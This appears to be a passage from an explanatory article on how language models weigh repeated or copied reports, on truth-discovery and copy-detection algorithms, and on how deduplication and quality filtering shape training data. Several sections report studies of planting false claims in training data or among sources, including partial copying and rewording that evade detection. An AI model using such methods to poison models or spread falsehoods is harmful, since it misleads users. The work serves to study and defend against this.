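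[*a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³] / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *ae*³].

Shao and colleagues chose *a* and *e* so that a single report always had a reliability of 0.65. They varied the dependence, which they defined as the correlation between one report being correct and another being correct. At a dependence of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199, so the ratio is 2.87. This is equivalent to 1.702 independent reports, since 1.857 raised to the power 1.702 is 2.87.

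| Dependence | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Weight by the normal formula | Probability of the claim, from even odds and the exact weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 65.0% |

The two models agree at the extremes and differ in between because reports carry information differently in each. A numerical estimate makes the average a little more precise whatever its value, but the worth of a yes-or-no report depends on the other reports from the same source. Once three yes-or-no reports from the same source agree at a dependence of 0.3, the reader can be about 98% sure what the source's view was. The main remaining doubt is whether that view is correct, which further reports from the same source can't resolve. However many agree, their combined ratio can't exceed *a*/(1 − *a*),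 which here is 2.98, equivalent to 1.77 independent reports. If two of the three reports are "yes" and one is "no", together they count as exactly one "yes" at any dependence below 1.

For the court's order and the ten summaries, a dependence of 0.3 is enough to bring the answer close to the one for exact copies. If the ten all come from one source, the odds of yes are 19/2.98, or 6.4, a probability of about 86%. Treating the summaries as independent would still give 4%.

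### Estimating reliability and copying together

So far the reliabilities and the dependence have been given. On the web, a reader usually knows neither. The reliability of a source depends on how many of its claims are true, but deciding which claims are true requires knowing which sources are reliable. Truth-discovery algorithms deal with this circle by guessing and then correcting the guess. A typical one runs as follows:

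1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Calculate the probability of each possible answer from the sources that support it, giving more weight to accurate ones.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

When a question has *n* equally likely false answers, the ratio for a source of accuracy *A* becomes *nA*/(1 − *A*), which reduces to *r*/(1 − *r*) when *n* is 1. An example in Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's *Data Fusion* (2015) has five false answers, so a source that is right only 40% of the time still counts in favor of the answer it gives.

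This loop treats sources as independent. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, added a way to detect copying. Two accurate sources will naturally share many true answers, but independent sources should rarely make the same mistake. Suppose sources err 20% of the time, there are 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of what it publishes. For each question, the probabilities for a pair of sources are:

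- *Same true answer*: 0.64 if they are independent and 0.768 if one copies the other, which multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2.
- *Same false answer*: 0.0004 if they are independent and 0.16 if one copies the other, which multiplies the odds by 400.
- *Different answers*: five times less likely if one copies the other, which multiplies the odds by 0.2.

A shared mistake is much weaker evidence on a yes-or-no question, because there is only one way to be wrong. The factor drops from 400 to about 4. Two sites that both say Pennsylvania requires disclosure may have misread the state's rules separately. The wrong date and matching wording in the Pennsylvania case are stronger evidence, because a site making its own mistake could have used many other dates and phrases.

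Dong and colleagues illustrated the method with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five, the second about three, and the third about two. The fourth and fifth copy the third, and the fifth adds errors. A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. The algorithm at first also assigned a probability of 0.87 to copying between the first two sources, because they share three answers. After it had chosen provisional answers, all three shared answers looked true and that probability fell to 0.18, while the probabilities of copying among the other three sources stayed high. A version that also estimated accuracy had all five researchers right by the fourth round. By the eleventh, its estimate of the first source's accuracy had risen from 0.52 to 0.97.

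The researchers then tested it on 877 online bookstores that listed author names for 1,263 computer-science books. They had the author names from the covers of 100 of these books.

| Method | Books with the correct authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Accuracy and copies | 87% |
| Accuracy, copies and similar spellings | 89% |

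Discounting copies helped more than weighting by accuracy. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy without checking for copies did worse than a simple majority vote, because the algorithm counted repetition as evidence of accuracy.

Bookstores that copied from others chose their sources better than at random. The ten most-copied stores had an estimated average accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for a group of 46 stores that the researchers checked against the book covers. But a majority vote among the ten most-copied stores got only 58% of books right.

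### When most sources share an error

The loop can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose ten guides each answer 100 questions about court rules. Seven copied the same 20 errors from an old template, and each added ten errors of its own on different questions. The other three make no errors. A loop that begins with a majority vote accepts the 20 shared errors as true. It then estimates the accuracy of each of the seven guides at 90% and each of the three correct guides at 80%, which makes the errors look even more certain in the next round.

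Copy detection won't fix this at that stage. Any two of the seven guides agree on 80 answers, all of which now look true, and differ on 20. With the factors used for the bookstores, that pattern is strong evidence that the two guides are independent. Dong and colleagues therefore check for copying before the first vote, when any shared answer might still be false.

Even so, their method failed in some simulations. In one, ten independent sources were wrong 90% of the time and nine copiers repeated one of them. The independent sources agreed so rarely that the copied answers scored slightly higher, and the copiers gradually came to dominate the results. In another simulation, dishonest sources tried to plant one false answer among 25 ordinary sources. A thousand exact copiers failed, but six sources succeeded when each copied only about half of its answers and chose the rest at random, which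 made them look independent. Four were enough when the source they copied was right about everything else. *Integrating Conflicting Data* dates from 2009, and language models have since made it easier to produce sites that vary their wording and are accurate on most subjects.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes another kind of copying that the method can miss. Sites that copy from a good source share few mistakes, so the method has little evidence of copying and counts them as separate confirmations. This does little harm while the source is right, but it makes the source's occasional errors look well supported.

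One remedy is to base the initial estimates of source accuracy on evidence from outside the collection. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues applied the loop to 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from more than two billion web pages. When every source started at an accuracy of 0.8, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities was 0.105. Setting each source's starting accuracy by how well it agreed with Freebase, a large database of facts, reduced the error to 0.054. The comparison is biased toward the second approach, because Freebase also supplied more than half of the labels used for scoring. For legal questions, a sample of answers checked against statutes and court opinions could serve the same purpose as Freebase.

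The researchers also had to distinguish a page's factual errors from mistakes their software made when extracting information from it. If the software wrongly extracted "Kenya" as Barack Obama's nationality from a page that said "USA", a simple loop would have lowered the page's score. A language model could likewise give too little weight to an accurate document that it misread.

Their scores measured accuracy rather than popularity. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's link-based measure, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The system didn't check for copying because no available method could handle billions of pages, so a site that scraped its facts from elsewhere would still count as an independent source.

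### Testing whether language models double-count

Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna on 2,976 problems. Each problem involved a yes-or-no fact and two independent sources that each issued three reports. The prompt gave the prior probability, the source of every report, the reliability of a report and the dependence between reports, so a short program could calculate the correct probability. The researchers scored each model by the squared difference between its answer and the correct one.

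They asked each question in several ways. One version listed the reports, and another added an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. This is a common remedy for double counting, but it discards any further evidence in the later reports. Suppose that two sources give three reports each, all six reports say yes, and the prior odds are even. If the dependence is 0, the reports err independently, even those from the same source, and the correct probability is 97.6%. A model that follows the instruction uses only two reports and answers 77.5%, which would be correct if the dependence were 1.

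Before querying any model, we can calculate how much error such a rule causes. The table gives the average squared error for a program that follows each rule perfectly.

| Dependence | Count every report | Count each source's first report | Count each source's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

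Taking the majority of each source's reports works better than taking only the first, unless a source's reports are fully dependent on each other. Both rules give each source one vote, but the first report may disagree with most of the others.

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability on all but one or two of the 2,976 problems. When given the instruction, they followed the rule exactly every time, and their average squared error at a dependence of 0 rose from almost nothing to 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points.

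The instruction is meant for models like Haiku, which gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence. At full dependence, Haiku treated three copies as 2.9 independent reports. The instruction reduced its error there by 0.030 but increased it by 0.030 at zero dependence, where the reports Haiku was told to ignore were real evidence.

Luna had the opposite weakness, often ignoring the reports and repeating the prior probability, as it did in more than half of its answers. The instruction reduced its error by 0.014 at a dependence of 0, even though Luna rarely followed it. Only 165 of its 744 answers matched the rule, and in all but one of those the rule's answer was the prior. At the other levels of dependence, any effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

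A gentler note, which told the models to avoid both over-counting and under-counting, did almost no harm to any of the four but helped Haiku much less at full dependence. A developer would have to test either prompt on the particular model before using it. Checking that the model obeys is not enough, because Opus and Sol obeyed perfectly and got worse.

These problems also supplied the numbers that are hardest to find in practice. In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers described the dependence in words instead of giving the exact figure. Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer on only 319 of 998 problems, and Sol on 435. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since nobody could recover the exact figure from the description. The main experiment shows that the best models can do the arithmetic, but it doesn't test whether they can tell from a set of web pages who copied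 whom.

Other 2026 studies that Shao and colleagues cite come closer to that situation. Krishna and colleagues found that models checking medical claims gave too much credit to several papers from the same trial, and that models did not always use the connection even when they recognised it. Gao and colleagues found that telling models where documents came from could also weaken the effect of documents that were not copies, lowering the log-odds by 0.04 to 0.12, which reduces the odds by 4% to 11%. Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence can improve weaker models and harm stronger ones.

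*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, judged claims in news reports by the number of reports, even with a note that the reports shared a source. Removing the copies made Llama 3.2 less likely to accept repeated lies, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 percentage points, because repetition had been raising that too.

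## What models learn when training documents disagree

In Shao and colleagues' tests, the best models weighed repeated reports correctly when the prompt stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. Training documents don't include those figures. Training pushes a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, so by default a model should favor whichever version appears more often. Experiments with conflicting documents test whether it does, and whether anything besides frequency matters.

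### How the experiments work

Researchers often use invented facts because a model can't already know them. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, made up 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting versions of each person's details. For example, Olivia Hamilton was born in Toronto in 1921 in one version and in Tokyo in 1878 in the other. Each version appeared in five biographies, and the two sets of biographies also differed in one property, such as spelling or writing style.

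After training a model on all the biographies, the researchers showed it pairs of short statements that gave different versions of the same detail. They calculated each statement's probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. In this kind of research, a model's "preference" for a version is only the share of pairs in which that version's statement got the higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

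Researchers can use the same design to test other properties, such as how many documents carry each version or whether the errors in the false documents agree with one another. Some use real facts instead, which shows how new text competes with what the model learned earlier.

### Frequency and recall

The effect of frequency is easiest to study in OLMo, a family of models whose training text, the Dolma corpus, is public. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version with seven billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both of its parts, such as "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, and it was already that strong after less than a tenth of the training.

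Frequency is a weaker guide to whether the model gets any single fact right. For English, the best rule predicted a correct answer whenever at least 108 documents mentioned both parts of the fact, and it was right 82% of the time. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have worked nearly as well. The count also doesn't depend on what the documents assert, so a page denying that Pennsylvania requires AI disclosure would count as much as a page claiming that it does.

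Rare facts can be disproportionately hard to learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports experiments in which models were trained on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies made up a small share *r* of the mixture, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially with 1/*r*, or even faster. Under the simplest such law, if a share of 1% took 1,000 steps, a share of 0.5% would take a million. A correction that appears on only a few pages might therefore have almost no effect, even after long training.

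The largest models now store most facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, but they can't always retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original article up to the point where the answer appeared, then having it continue the text or asking it for the answer. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the article, in different phrasings and in both directions. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason before answering.

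Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. A model could therefore store the correct version of a disputed rule and still answer with the version that more pages repeat, although Calderon and colleagues did not test disputed facts.

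Recall also depends on which name comes first. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger OLMo model with yes-or-no questions about married couples in which one spouse appeared often in the corpus and the other rarely. The model confirmed 71% of the marriages when the question began with the better-known spouse and 45% when it began with the other. The gap disappeared when both spouses appeared often.

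### Continued training on false claims

Developers often update a model by continuing its training on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the training of four small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and varied the share of false text. They paired each of 52 well-established facts, such as that hockey players hit a puck, with a plausible falsehood, such as that they hit a ball. The training text repeated both versions in the style of encyclopedias, news stories, forum posts and other documents.

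| False share of the training text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

The abstract reports "over 55%" false answers when at least half the documents give the false version, but the detailed results show this only when 90% or 100% do. Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. If 30% of answers matched neither version at an even split, and 30% were false, then 43% of the answers that matched either version were false. That is close to the 50% that frequency alone would predict, with a small advantage for what the models already knew.

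Models often gave the correct answer through many rounds of training and then switched to a wrong one within a few. When all the training text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Early in training, the models could also produce false justifications for their new answers, such as that helium has four protons. However, the training text covered only the test facts. In a real update, other material would surround the false claims, and the change would probably be slower.

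A model can also learn a false story without learning its exact wording. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models trained on false posts about real bushfires in Australia. Police had announced legal action against more than 180 people, a broader category than arrests for arson. After training on the false posts, the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral posts and 3 of 36 after corrected ones. Thirteen of those 15 answers came from prompts that did not mention arson. Searching for the number 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. Across training runs, the number of false answers ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12.

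### Random errors and coherent errors

Websites that make mistakes independently tend to make different ones, while those that copy from one source repeat the same mistake. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this difference affects what a model learns when correct and incorrect answers are equally common.

One researcher generated 5,000 mathematics problems and wrote out each one twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the random condition, each wrong solution contained a randomly chosen error. In the coherent condition, all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed the same false rule. He then trained small language models on these texts from scratch.

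Comparing the probabilities of the correct solution and a wrong one is a misleading test when errors are random. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct but can't predict which of 12 possible errors a wrong solution will contain. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.042. The correct solution is then 12 times as probable as each wrong one, even though the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data.

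Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced for a problem:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + *P*(error 1) + *P*(error 2) + …].

In the example, the share is 0.5/(0.5 + 12 × 0.042), or 50%, as expected for a model that only matches frequencies. The table compares the two measures.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors, summed share | Coherent errors, summed share |
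|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors. It did prefer the correct solution, but by only 9 points over chance, compared with 37 points in the pairwise test. On a second set of problems, the share was almost the same, at 59.4%.

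Small models give some probability to answers that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low shares do not show that they preferred errors. Even after training on correct solutions alone, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave about a third of its probability to wrong solutions.

The correct solution had no advantage over the coherent errors at any model size. Shares fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the shares were 49.3% to 50.7% for coherent errors and 54.5% to 56.8% for random errors. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo" throughout. The true paragraph had no advantage there either.

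When coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions, models usually favored the more common false solution. They preferred it in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Random errors had less effect. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

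An earlier version of the paper made larger claims, which the title still reflects. Krestnikov had argued that training prefers whichever set of answers takes less information to describe, so models should favor complicated falsehoods less than simple ones. His main evidence was that the correct solution won 47% of comparisons against one false rule but 79% when the wrong solutions came from two rules at random. The summed share was 47.9% in the first case and 47.8% in the second, so the jump came from dividing the false probability between two answers. In a second experiment, he made a single false rule more complicated by increasing its number of constants from 1 to 64, but the summed share did not rise.

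He withdrew the claim about complexity. He also withdrew the claims that coherent errors beat correct answers and that models of every size prefer correct answers to random errors.

The simplest coherent rule in the second experiment is an exception. It added the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem and left the rest of the working correct. Between the correct solution and the one that followed this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 55.6% of the probability, and the 3.5-million-parameter model gave it 62.6%. Given this result, which Krestnikov cannot explain, it would be wrong to conclude that models never favor the truth over a consistent falsehood.

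The deciding factor seems to be whether a model can predict the error. When Krestnikov used one visible digit in each problem to determine which of ten constants corrupted the answer, the correct share fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models. These models still assigned more probability to the correct solution than to the particular wrong one used in training, so the drop may mean only that they were less certain of the arithmetic.

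Dong and colleagues' truth-discovery method gives less weight to sites that share a mistake, because a shared mistake suggests that one site copied another. Ordinary training has no such step, so each copy of a mistake makes it easier for the model to learn.

### Writing style and agreement with the majority

Li and colleagues used their invented biographies to test whether models learn more readily from some styles than others. After training on equal numbers of both versions, Meta's LLaMA 2 7B preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 63.9% of test statements. It preferred newspapers to social media posts in 60.7% and correct spelling to poor spelling in 59.5%, but showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. Each version competed with only one other, so probability could not be split among several false alternatives, and Krestnikov's objection to pairwise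 scores does not apply.

The averages combine results that differ widely by type of fact. The newspaper version won 80.1% of the comparisons with novels for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers. When the researchers rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel, to check whether the model was simply matching the style of the test, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the comparisons.

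Their explanation is that newspapers and scientific reports agree with other documents more often than novels do, and that models learn to use style as a sign of this agreement. To test it, they added the names of invented newspapers to some biographies. For one group of people, most of the other biographies supported newspaper A's version over newspaper B's, by up to nine to one. For a second group, the model was trained on only one biography from each newspaper. It came to prefer newspaper A's version for the second group too, and this preference grew with the size of the majority in the first group. When both newspapers had equal support, the model showed almost no preference.

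The researchers even reversed the original result. When nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels, the model preferred novels to newspapers. A model can evidently learn how much weight a named source deserves, which matters for labelling training documents with their source. But the model judged sources by their agreement with the majority, so it can fail as truth-discovery algorithms do when most documents share an error.

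This early result comes from models that are now old, and the effect varied widely. The preference for newspapers over social media ranged from 57.2% to 77.3% across four models of similar size. No one seems to have replicated the style experiment since. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used a similar method to write conflicting biographies but did not compare styles. They knew of only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within a model's own knowledge, including Li and colleagues'.

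### TruthfulQA and personas

Earlier work anticipated these findings. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models are better at imitating whatever people write. A popular misconception is a coherent error, and Krestnikov presents his coherent condition as a controlled version of the same observation.

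Researchers still routinely use the TruthfulQA benchmark, but a good score is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a new falsehood. The models in Churina and colleagues' experiments learned dozens of false answers while their TruthfulQA scores stayed largely stable.

In 2024 Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed that models learn to recognise types of author, or personas, and infer from cues in a text whether its author belongs to a truthful type. Before a model answered a question, they could predict from its internal activity whether the answer would be true. The experiment with invented newspapers fits this account and suggests how a model might decide which authors are truthful. A model that decided this way would also judge authors who repeat a popular error to be truthful. The persona account is a plausible hypothesis, but none of the later experiments described here tested it directly.

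### Two versions in one model

A model trained on conflicting versions of a fact may retain both. Pham and colleagues trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had conflicting entries for their university or employer. They estimated what each model would have answered at successive layers, the stages through which it processes text. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the prediction became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, certainty kept rising in a model trained without the conflicts but fell in the one trained with them, as the second answer gained probability.

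The researchers could sometimes change the answer by replacing the activity in one late layer with activity from the conflict-free model. At layer 44 of GPT-2 XL, this worked in 21% of cases for invented people but only 9% for real-world facts. Findings about invented facts may therefore apply only partly to real ones.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, studied much larger models and disagreements that occur naturally on the web. They collected 1,094 questions to which published sources give two answers, and asked 32 models without letting them look anything up. For example, one website gave Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another as August 27. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to 45.3%. On questions about government and civic affairs, models gave both answers 12.0% of the time on average.

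Pan and colleagues counted supporting documents in a public web corpus to estimate how often the models had seen each answer. Models were more likely to give only one answer when the documents strongly favored one side. They gave both answers more often when the less common one had more support. An increase of one standard deviation in that support was associated with a rise of 15 percentage points in how often models gave both. These are correlations, and the corpus was only a stand-in for the undisclosed text that most of the models were trained on.

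Mother Teresa was born on August 26 and baptised the next day, which probably explains why August 27 also appears as her birth date. A model that weighed the sources correctly and gave only August 26 would lose credit, because the score measures completeness rather than correctness.

### A polished error on many websites

Paxton's entry on Pennsylvania was formally written and correctly spelled, and at least one other site used the same wording. The experiments suggest that a model would easily learn such an entry if it spread widely before a developer collected training data. Copies would make the entry more frequent in the data, and because they matched exactly, it would not have the small disadvantage of errors that differ from one another. Its formal style would give it an advantage over a correct social media post, but little or none over a court order, which is just as formal.

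Applying these findings to today's largest models extrapolates from much smaller ones. Krestnikov's models had at most about three billion parameters, and those in the style experiments had about seven billion. The researchers also trained them on narrow sets of problems or facts about invented people, often repeated many times. A large model has been trained on far more legal text, so it might detect that a claim about Pennsylvania is inconsistent with the rest of its training. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that frequency still matters at that scale, but they didn't measure the effects of style or coherent errors.

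Prior knowledge should protect models less on obscure points of law than it did in Churina and colleagues' experiments. Their models had already learned from many examples that hockey players use a puck. A false entry about a county court's filing rule may be the first text on the subject that a model is trained on, and perhaps the only one.

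## Filtering and deduplicating the training data

Ordinary training gives a claim more weight each time it appears, so developers can change what a model learns by choosing which documents to include and how often. They usually remove near-copies first, then score the rest and drop low-scoring documents or include them less often. They can also add or repeat primary texts and check documents against a trusted reference. Developers have mostly judged these steps by benchmark scores, and there is little evidence on whether the steps make the training data more accurate.

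### Finding near-copies

To find exact copies, software computes a hash for each document, a number that depends on every character in it, and compares the numbers. Near-copies take more work. The software splits each document into overlapping sequences of words, often five words long, and measures how many of them two documents have in common:

similarity = sequences in both documents / distinct sequences in either document.

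A 300-word page contains 296 five-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 291 of 301 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.97. Changing every fifth word leaves no sequence intact, so the similarity falls to 0 even if the meaning stays the same.

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function gives every sequence a random-looking number, and the software keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every sequence in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two documents' smallest numbers match only if both contain that sequence. The chance of a match therefore equals the documents' similarity, and repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate of it.

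Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they built FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text, at the AI company Hugging Face. They used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treated two documents as copies if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. For documents with similarity *s*, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

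which is 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and over 99.9% at 0.9. From each cluster of copies, they kept one document at random.

Near-duplicate detection measures how much text two pages share, regardless of which words differ. If a law firm corrects "must disclose" to "should disclose" on a 300-word page, the old and new versions are near-duplicates, and keeping one at random may preserve the error. But two 500-word pages that share only a false ten-word sentence have 6 of 986 five-word sequences in common, so both stay in the corpus.

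*Olmo 3* (2025) describes more recent practice at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. Its developers started with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. They then deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, which is much longer than a typical false sentence. From each cluster of near-copies, they kept the most recently crawled document. That should usually favor a corrected page, although old text reposted on another site can have a later crawl date.

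Developers can also choose which duplicate to keep by its source. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), when two documents are similar enough, the software removes the one that ranks lower by source priority and document quality. A developer could use such a ranking to keep a court's own copy of an order instead of a blog's reprint.

Removing more duplicates doesn't always improve the data. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 of their web snapshots, starting from the newest, which eliminated up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They then trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on text they had removed from it, and the second model did better. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, probably because good pages are more likely to stay online or be copied, so they had duplicates in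 later snapshots and were removed. In the end, they removed duplicates only within each snapshot.

The Olmo 3 developers likewise treat a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese whose developers go further. They remove the copies but give the remaining document a weight that grows with the number of copies, up to a cap. The most-copied bookstores in Dong and colleagues' study were also more accurate than average, which gives this approach some support. But the weight also gives widely copied errors back some of their advantage.

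### Copies in the news

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* reports the most direct test of whether removing copies keeps out false claims. The researchers took 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies were not in the sample. Of 150 linked pairs they examined, 123 showed real dependence, mostly wire stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, and syndicated content. The other 27 matched only because of shared boilerplate such as login pages.

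They then asked four models to judge claims about invented people. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

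The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had no other evidence. Llama 3.2 seemed to respond to the number of outlets, because it accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from the same outlet.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its acceptance rate too far in response to the note. Three copies should count as one report, so the rate should have fallen to about 64%, but it fell to zero, even for true claims. The model also ignored a false note that the copies were independent, so it seems to have treated the notes as warnings rather than as information about how many sources there were.

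In a further experiment, a model judged claims from a stream of news, and a second, smaller model trained on the claims it accepted. The researchers showed the judge either every report or only one from each group that software had linked as copies. In simulations where each lie had one original report and ten copies, showing one report per group reduced the share of lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points across the four judges. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

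The text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. The researchers added a test that compares names, numbers and quotations. The software treats a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are missing from a similar earlier report. The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports.

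They tried both methods on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. The table gives the share of false claims accepted.

| How the false claim spread | phi4, every report | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, every report | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
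| Two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The result for reprints is partly circular, because the same text-matching software had found those reprints. The method fails on colluding sources because they coordinate on a lie without copying each other's text. It also misses most articles that reporters write from the same press release or wire story. Reporters usually add names and figures, and the test recognised only 17% of such articles as dependent.

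These results are about removing copies before a judge sees the evidence, not removing them from a training corpus. When the smaller model trained on every report without a judge, it learned 86% of the lies about invented people, and it still learned 83% when it trained only on the first report of each claim. Its training was intensive enough that accepting a claim once was usually enough for the model to learn it, but the number of repetitions matters much more in large-scale training.

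### How a quality classifier works

After removing copies, developers score the remaining text. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus selected from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They used 410,000 of these ratings to train a small classifier to score pages and checked it against the other 50,000. They then applied it to all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the filtered corpus scored higher than those trained on FineWeb on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, with 37% instead of 33% on MMLU and 57% instead of 46% on ARC.

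*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces the rating instructions with small changes. They award points for relevance to school curricula, coherence and a clear writing style, but none for accuracy. The highest rating is for text free of "non-educational or complex content", which rules out most statutes. The classifier has a limit of 512 tokens, so it would probably score a long court opinion on little more than the caption and the list of lawyers. Penedo and colleagues found that the filter reduced the share of pages about business, finance and law.

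DCLM, another well-known corpus from 2024, instead used a classifier trained to distinguish a reference set from ordinary web text. The reference set combined answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with a collection of instructions and responses for training chatbots. The Olmo 3 developers used the same two sources and added chatbot conversations. Their standard of quality is therefore mostly secondary text. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu do better on school-style tests, while models trained on DCLM do better on two tests of common sense.

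If such a classifier works perfectly, its score for a document *x* is

score(*x*) = *P*(*x* in the reference set) / [*P*(*x* in the reference set) + *P*(*x* in ordinary web text)].

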